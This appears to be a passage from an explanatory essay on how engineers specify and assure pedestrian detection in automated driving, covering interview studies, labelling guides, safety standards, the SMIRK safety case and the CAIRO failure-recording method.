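Timing matters as much as position. If an attacker runs forward at 8 m/s while a defender steps up at 4 m/s, the gap between them changes by 24 centimetres between camera measurements. A sensor in the ball recorded the ball's movement 500 times a second, which narrowed the moment of the kick to two milliseconds, during which the gap changes by about 2.4 centimetres. Officials then checked the moment of the kick and the offside line before the referee received the decision.

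Tracking a football match avoids most of the difficulties of perceiving a road. The cameras are fixed, the pitch has known markings, and the system tracks two teams and one ball. Football's lawmakers can also settle awkward cases in advance, as they did by ruling that the arm ends level with the bottom of the armpit.

Even so, the formula determines only position. Being in an offside position is an offence only if the player becomes involved, for instance by blocking the goalkeeper's view. The referee judges that, and also whether a defender played the ball deliberately, which can cancel the offside, or only deflected it. These judgments depend on what the players could see and were trying to do, so football's rule-makers left them to the referee, who can stop the match and watch the replay.

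## Interviews with engineers and the safety standards they follow

Football's lawmakers could define where an arm ends before anyone built the offside system, but teams that build perception systems for cars have to make thousands of similar decisions, many of them during development. Researchers in Gothenburg, Sweden, have interviewed such teams since 2021 about how they write requirements for data, labels and monitors.

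### The interview studies

Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people in seven group sessions for *Automotive Perception Software Development*. The participants came from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, which labels images for others. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) used the same interviews to study how teams turn safety goals into requirements.

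The researchers tagged each passage of the transcripts with a topic. They began with topics from their interview questions and added others as they came up, and a second group then checked the tags. Few new topics appeared after the fifth session. At a later workshop, 25 people from industry voted on which problems mattered most, and inconsistent labelling ranked first among the annotation problems. That ranking is weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that inconsistent labelling received five of 31 votes and three other topics received four each.

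Three other interview studies address related topics. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports ten interviews in the car, telecoms and camera industries. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about instructions for labellers. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people, including staff of Volvo, Scania and Cruise.

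The answers agree closely, but the studies are not independent. The lead authors all work at Chalmers University of Technology or the University of Gothenburg, and some co-authors work for companies in the same industry. Interviews also record what people find difficult, and none of these studies measured whether a team with better written requirements built a better detector.

### From a safety goal to a training set

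Engineers usually start with a goal for the whole vehicle and break it down into requirements for each part. One of Habibullah and colleagues' participants gave the example that a car should hit an object no more than once in a billion hours. Supporting that claim by driving alone would take about three billion hours without a collision, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for some 340 years. The team therefore needs smaller requirements that it can test.

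Suppose a car meets ten crossing pedestrians an hour and hits every one it fails to detect. To meet the goal, it can fail to detect only one in ten billion. If a camera system and a radar system each miss one in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million, which is still 100 times too often. A participant described using several sensors and algorithms in parallel as a way to get "reasonable requirements on every perception component". But if a shared cause makes every sensor miss the same one pedestrian in a million, the car can't meet the goal, however well each sensor detects the rest.

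Working out what the labels must be like is even harder. One engineer could estimate how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to draw the boxes, because that depends on how the software uses them. A supplier in Heyn and colleagues' study complained of customers who required that he "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". Another participant asked whether a detector that finds every pedestrian is good enough if half its detections are false. The safety goal alone can't settle that, because it doesn't limit needless braking.

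Requirements for the data were often vague. Interviewees in Heyn and colleagues' study of monitors were told to collect images "under varying weather conditions", but not how much rain or snow to include. An annotation specialist asked how anyone could show that a dataset had enough children and enough variety among them. Variety is harder to measure than number because it requires a list of the differences between children that affect detection.

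The operational design domain defines the conditions that the data must cover, but some interviewees said that the domain also depended on what data they had. A safety engineer described how the team repeatedly tests the system, finds conditions it handles badly and adds restrictions until the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo did something similar on public roads when it added restrictions after its recalls. This is sensible engineering, but it means that a team can't finish the data requirements before it starts building.

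One participant interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues had given up on the traditional order of writing full requirements before testing, and thought it "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". His team would start with rough requirements and learn the rest through testing.

Runtime monitors raise similar problems. A monitor needs a condition for raising an alarm, and interviewees did not know which measure of confidence corresponded to a correct detection. Some could not examine the model's internal states because the supplier kept them secret. Monitors also use scarce computing power and reject some correct outputs. If a detector finds 95% of pedestrians and a monitor wrongly rejects 3% of those detections, the system finds about 92%. One interviewee objected that his industry had moved responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when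 it should rest on both.

Saeeda and Abraham add that written requirements become outdated as teams retrain models and replace sensors, and they call the accumulated mismatch "requirements debt". Waymo's school bus violations in 2025 show why it matters, since a change in the cars' predictions exposed a conflict that had rarely arisen with earlier software. The interviews are less direct evidence, because several of the quotations describe fast-changing technology rather than requirements that had fallen behind it. Saeeda and Abraham's account of how the debt builds up is plausible, but they give no measure of how common or harmful it is.

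### How labelling guides define a pedestrian

A team that can't define a pedestrian in a requirement still has to tell labellers which people to mark. The class definitions of Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities, have the labeller imagine the human moving one metre and stopping again. The label is "person" if the human would walk that metre and "rider" if they would use a device to cover it.

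The test settles many cases quickly. A woman on a bench counts as a person because she would get up and walk. A man pushing a bicycle counts as a person until he gets on, when he becomes a rider. A wheelchair user counts as a rider, like cyclists and motorcyclists.

That last decision is consistent but may be a poor one for a car. Uber's software in 2018 predicted movement partly from labels and expected bicycles to follow the lane. A system that treated all riders this way could wrongly expect a wheelchair user crossing the road to follow the lane too. The nuScenes dataset instead has separate pedestrian classes for people in wheelchairs and for construction workers. A developer who combines the two datasets must decide which definition to keep and may have to relabel thousands of pictures.

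Both definitions are about humans, so they exclude a person on a poster. But the labeller has only the image, and a life-size figure on a bus shelter poster can look much like someone waiting for the bus. A labelling guide also has to cover reflections, statues and shop dummies.

Labellers also have to decide where to draw the box. A participant in Saeeda and colleagues' study said that labellers interpret "mark only visible parts" differently. Suppose a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian. One labeller boxes the visible half, and another estimates where the feet are and boxes the whole body. The two boxes have an intersection over union of 0.5, the usual minimum for a correct detection, so if the car hid slightly more, a detector trained on one labeller's boxes would fail a test based on the other's. Software that uses the bottom edge of the box to estimate how far away a person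 is would also get different answers from the two labels.

Guides grow long as teams add such cases. Saeeda and colleagues, citing a 2020 report, say guides often exceed 140 pages. Gaps in edge-case coverage still came up in 16 of their 19 interviews, including the open question of whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One participant saw a contradiction between keeping guidelines concise and covering every detail. Another said that the more he tried to define edge cases, the more exceptions he found, a complaint similar to McCarthy's about the rowboat.

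Some labels depend on events that a single image doesn't show. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study had to label whether each vehicle was "in our lane" and asked what that phrase means when his own car is changing lanes. Labellers who answer differently produce contradictory examples, so the trained network has no consistent rule to learn.

Adding a property to a labelling guide halfway through is expensive because labellers have to correct the batches they have already finished. One interviewee said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. Another team could not trace which version of the labels had caused a problem. Saeeda and colleagues recommend recording which version of the guide each batch followed, testing guides on labellers before wide use and sending unclear cases to experts. These proposals are reasonable,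 but they come from the interviewees' advice and the study did not test them.

### Standards for hazards nobody has listed

Traditional safety engineering follows a V-shaped plan. On the way down, engineers break the vehicle's requirements into requirements for each part. On the way up, they test each part, and then the whole vehicle, against those requirements. These tests don't check for anything the requirements leave out. If nobody wrote that the car must detect wheelchair users, it can pass every test and still be dangerous. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, write in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system".

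ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, for example when an undamaged camera and a correctly installed network miss a pedestrian in low sun. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, summarise its process:

1. The team writes requirements, identifies risks and works out what conditions could trigger them.
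2. It tests the system in the hazardous scenarios it knows about.
3. It searches for unknown hazardous scenarios and adds any it finds to the known ones.
4. It estimates how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are to cause harm. If the risk is too high, it changes the system and starts again.

A team can therefore comply with ISO 21448 without a complete list, provided it can argue that the missing cases are unlikely to hurt anyone. The Good-Turing estimate is one way to quantify what is missing, if the team has a representative record of past cases. Borg and colleagues point out that each organisation must decide how to collect the evidence and whether it is enough. Two companies could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

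Engineers in Heyn and colleagues' monitor study found ISO 26262 of little help. One noted that it gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a development process for software. Another wanted guidance on whether training data are representative. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses such complaints by adapting ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, with more attention to data and tools.

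According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already done the hardest step, converting the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says that nobody has such figures for cars that drive themselves under some conditions but may hand control back to a person. Many of the interviewees could not complete this step from safety goal to component either.

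Compliance is evidence that a company looked for hazards in an organised way, which Uber did poorly before the Tempe crash. It doesn't show whether compliant cars crash less. That would require comparing their crash rates with those of similar cars built without the standard, and the fleet data published so far don't allow it.

The National Academies describe the training data as the real specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Users have to assume that the network responds sensibly to inputs that fall between the examples. If the data show a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 40, the network should also find one at 30. The assumption is much less safe for a pedestrian in a carnival costume, who doesn't fall between any two examples.

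The report recommends dividing the operational design domain into scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each, so that good results on common scenes can't hide failures on rare ones. Each learned component should also have a novelty detector. But these detectors can miss new objects, because a network tends to represent only the features that its training task required. A network trained to separate cars from lorries may represent little except size, so its detector could fail to flag a horse-drawn cart as big as a car. Collecting examples of novelty is also paradoxical, since engineers will usually train on any picture they have of something new.

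Another suggestion is to have several teams write the requirements independently and compare the results. The overlap can even provide an estimate of what all of them missed. Suppose one team lists 60 hazards, a second lists 50, and 40 appear on both lists. If the teams found hazards independently, the second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds, and so probably found about two-thirds of all hazards:

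$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75$$

The two lists together contain 70 hazards, so about five are missing. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same hazards, as two teams from the same company may well do. Close agreement between the lists is reassuring only if the teams had different reasons for overlooking hazards.

The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives little weight to rare events. They call for components with verified accuracy throughout the domain. In the same chapter, however, they state that new cases will appear even inside the domain, and that nobody can check before deployment whether the known new cases resemble future ones. Verified accuracy throughout the domain is therefore a research goal, and for now they rely on a continuing cycle of detecting new cases,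 collecting data and retraining.

### Requirements for one pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, show how far a determined team can get with one narrow task. They begin with a single requirement for the vehicle, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive requirements for the detector:

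- It must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
- It must not miss anyone in more than one of five frames.
- It must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The distance comes from how quickly the car can stop comfortably. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a speed of 60 km/h and braking that removes 20 km/h each second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers

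$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 16.7 \text{ m/s} \times 3 \text{ s} \approx 25 \text{ metres}$$

They nevertheless put the stopping distance at around 50 metres. The other 25 metres would give the system a useful margin of 1.5 seconds to detect the person and react, but the stated braking rate doesn't account for them. An advantage of writing the numbers down is that a reader can find such a gap with simple arithmetic.

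The limit on missed frames accounts for how misses are distributed, which average accuracy doesn't. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians in 95% of frames. If its misses are random, it misses a person at least twice in about 2.3% of five-frame sequences, and soon detects them again. If it instead finds 95% of people in every frame and never finds the other 5%, its average is the same, but it misses those people all the way to the crossing.

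The requirements for boxes also differ from the usual score, which measures overlap with the ideal box and can rank an unacceptable box above an acceptable one. A labeller's box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in either dimension. A box that is 10% too large in both dimensions is acceptable with an overlap of only 1/1.21, or 0.83, while one that cuts off the lowest 5% of the person fails with an overlap of 0.95.

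Gauerhof and colleagues are less precise about how varied the data must be. In five requirements, they specify that it must include a "sufficient range" of surroundings, pedestrians, distances, degrees of concealment and system faults, but how much is sufficient remains a judgement. They also assume that people cross only at the crossing, which keeps the example manageable but excludes cases like the Tempe crash.

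### Partial definitions and human eyesight

Salay and Czarnecki (2019), in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*, accept that nobody may be able to define a pedestrian completely. They argue that a team can usually still write down part of the definition and use it to make a learned component safer. For example, a team might require that anything labelled a pedestrian be less than 2.5 metres tall:

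$$\text{pedestrian}(x) \Rightarrow \text{height}(x) < 2.5 \text{ m}$$

A four-metre figure on a billboard fails this condition, if the system can measure its size, but a shop dummy passes. The condition can therefore rule objects out but cannot establish that one is a pedestrian. A team can use it to check labels, penalise mistakes in training or monitor the system at runtime. Partial conditions also have exceptions, such as a performer on stilts, so a car should not ignore an object merely because it fails one.

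*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), by Hu, Marsso and colleagues, uses people as the reference instead of a definition. If a change to an image, such as added fog or blur, doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either. The researchers measured how eight kinds of change affected the decisions of about 2,000 people, then used the results to test 13 image classifiers.

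In simplified form, let *T*₍c₎ be a change of strength *c*, and let *c*\* be the greatest strength at which people still do as well as on the original images. A model *f* must then satisfy

$$\text{accuracy}(f, T_c(X)) \ge \text{accuracy}(f, X) \quad \text{for all } c \le c^*$$

A model fails this requirement if it is right on 90% of clear images but on 84% of images with fog that doesn't make people less accurate, even if the customer asked for only 80%. The requirement is based on how people perform in the experiment, so nobody has to guess a fog level or list what a pedestrian looks like in fog.

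The method tests only chosen changes to existing images, so it doesn't cover new kinds of vehicle. The paper also requires the model's answer to stay the same under such changes, but a network that mislabels wheelchair users as "other" in both sunshine and fog would meet that requirement. Human eyesight may also be too low a standard at night, when lidar can measure distances that a driver can't judge.

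### The SMIRK safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies rarely publish theirs, so Borg and colleagues built a demonstrator called SMIRK and released both the software and the complete safety case for its learned component. SMIRK brakes automatically for pedestrians, but only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

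Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the requirements, the data, the training, the testing of the model and its behaviour in the finished system. For the requirements, they drew repeatedly on work by Gauerhof and colleagues. The team generated separate sets of images for development, internal testing and final verification, trained a YOLO detector, and added a check for inputs unlike the training data. They then tested the whole braking system in the simulator, because some dangerous failures don't show up when a model only labels still images.

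AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, which led to a large safety case even for one pedestrian on an empty road. A safety case for a city street would have to cover many more combinations of people, vehicles and weather.

Borg and colleagues report that simulated images were especially limited as examples of non-pedestrians, since a simulator contains only the objects that someone has modelled. They also report that the scores for object detection were so unintuitive that the team needed training to interpret them, and that the formula for choosing the best model contained important safety decisions.

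An invented example shows how much depends on that formula. Model A has a recall of 98% and a precision of 85%, while model B has a recall of 93% and a precision of 97%. The F1 score favours B by 0.95 to 0.91. The F2 score gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The default score favours model A over model B by 0.95 to 0.94. Model A misses 2% of pedestrians and B misses 7%, but A produces more false alarms, which could cause needless emergency stops. A programmer who keeps the default score decides for the whole project, perhaps without noticing, how to weigh missed pedestrians against false alarms.

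The safety case leaves out deliberate attacks, which ISO 21448 also excludes, and includes no evidence from real roads. The detector gives no explanation of its outputs. The team judged its own evidence sufficient, so the case shows what a complete argument looks like, but not that an independent assessor would accept it. Its openness is still valuable because outsiders can check the case for missing hazards, which they can rarely do with a commercial car.

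### Recording failures as they appear

All of these methods miss some cases, so teams need a way to record new failures so that others can test for them. *Context-Awareness and Interpretability of Rare Occurrences for Discovery and Formalization* (Polavaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called CAIRO. It combines several trained models to find the objects in a scene and stores them in a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts such as "this wheel is near that lane". A person who notices a failure writes a rule that describes it, and a program searches other scenes for the same pattern.

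One rule checks for a wheel that is separate from any vehicle and near a driving lane. Another checks for a pushchair that appears in one frame and is missing from the next. In a test with a deliberately misleading image, a small stop-sign patch on a large vehicle made one detector miss the vehicle. CAIRO's other models still identified the parts of the scene, and a rule for "traffic sign on a vehicle" flagged the scene.

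The rules are easier to read and share than a folder of strange pictures. But they rely on the output of detectors, and they have the usual weaknesses of that approach. The pushchair rule fires whether the detector lost the pushchair or a parent wheeled it out of view. A rule meant to catch cyclists misusing a pedestrian crossing checks only for a bicycle near a crossing with people nearby, so it would also flag someone correctly pushing a bicycle across.

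If the graph contains no number plate for a car, CAIRO can treat the plate as unknown or as absent. A search for cars without plates requires the second reading, but then every car whose plate the detector misses becomes a false result, and circumscription carries the same risk.

Polavaram and colleagues say that the combinations that trigger failures are finite, which may be true of any fixed vocabulary of objects and relations. But that doesn't help with an object missing from the vocabulary until somebody adds a word for it. They present their examples as demonstrations and report no measurements, so nobody yet knows what share of failures CAIRO finds, how many false alarms it raises or whether detectors improve when teams use its records. For now, a person has to notice each new kind of failure before anyone can write a rule to search for it.
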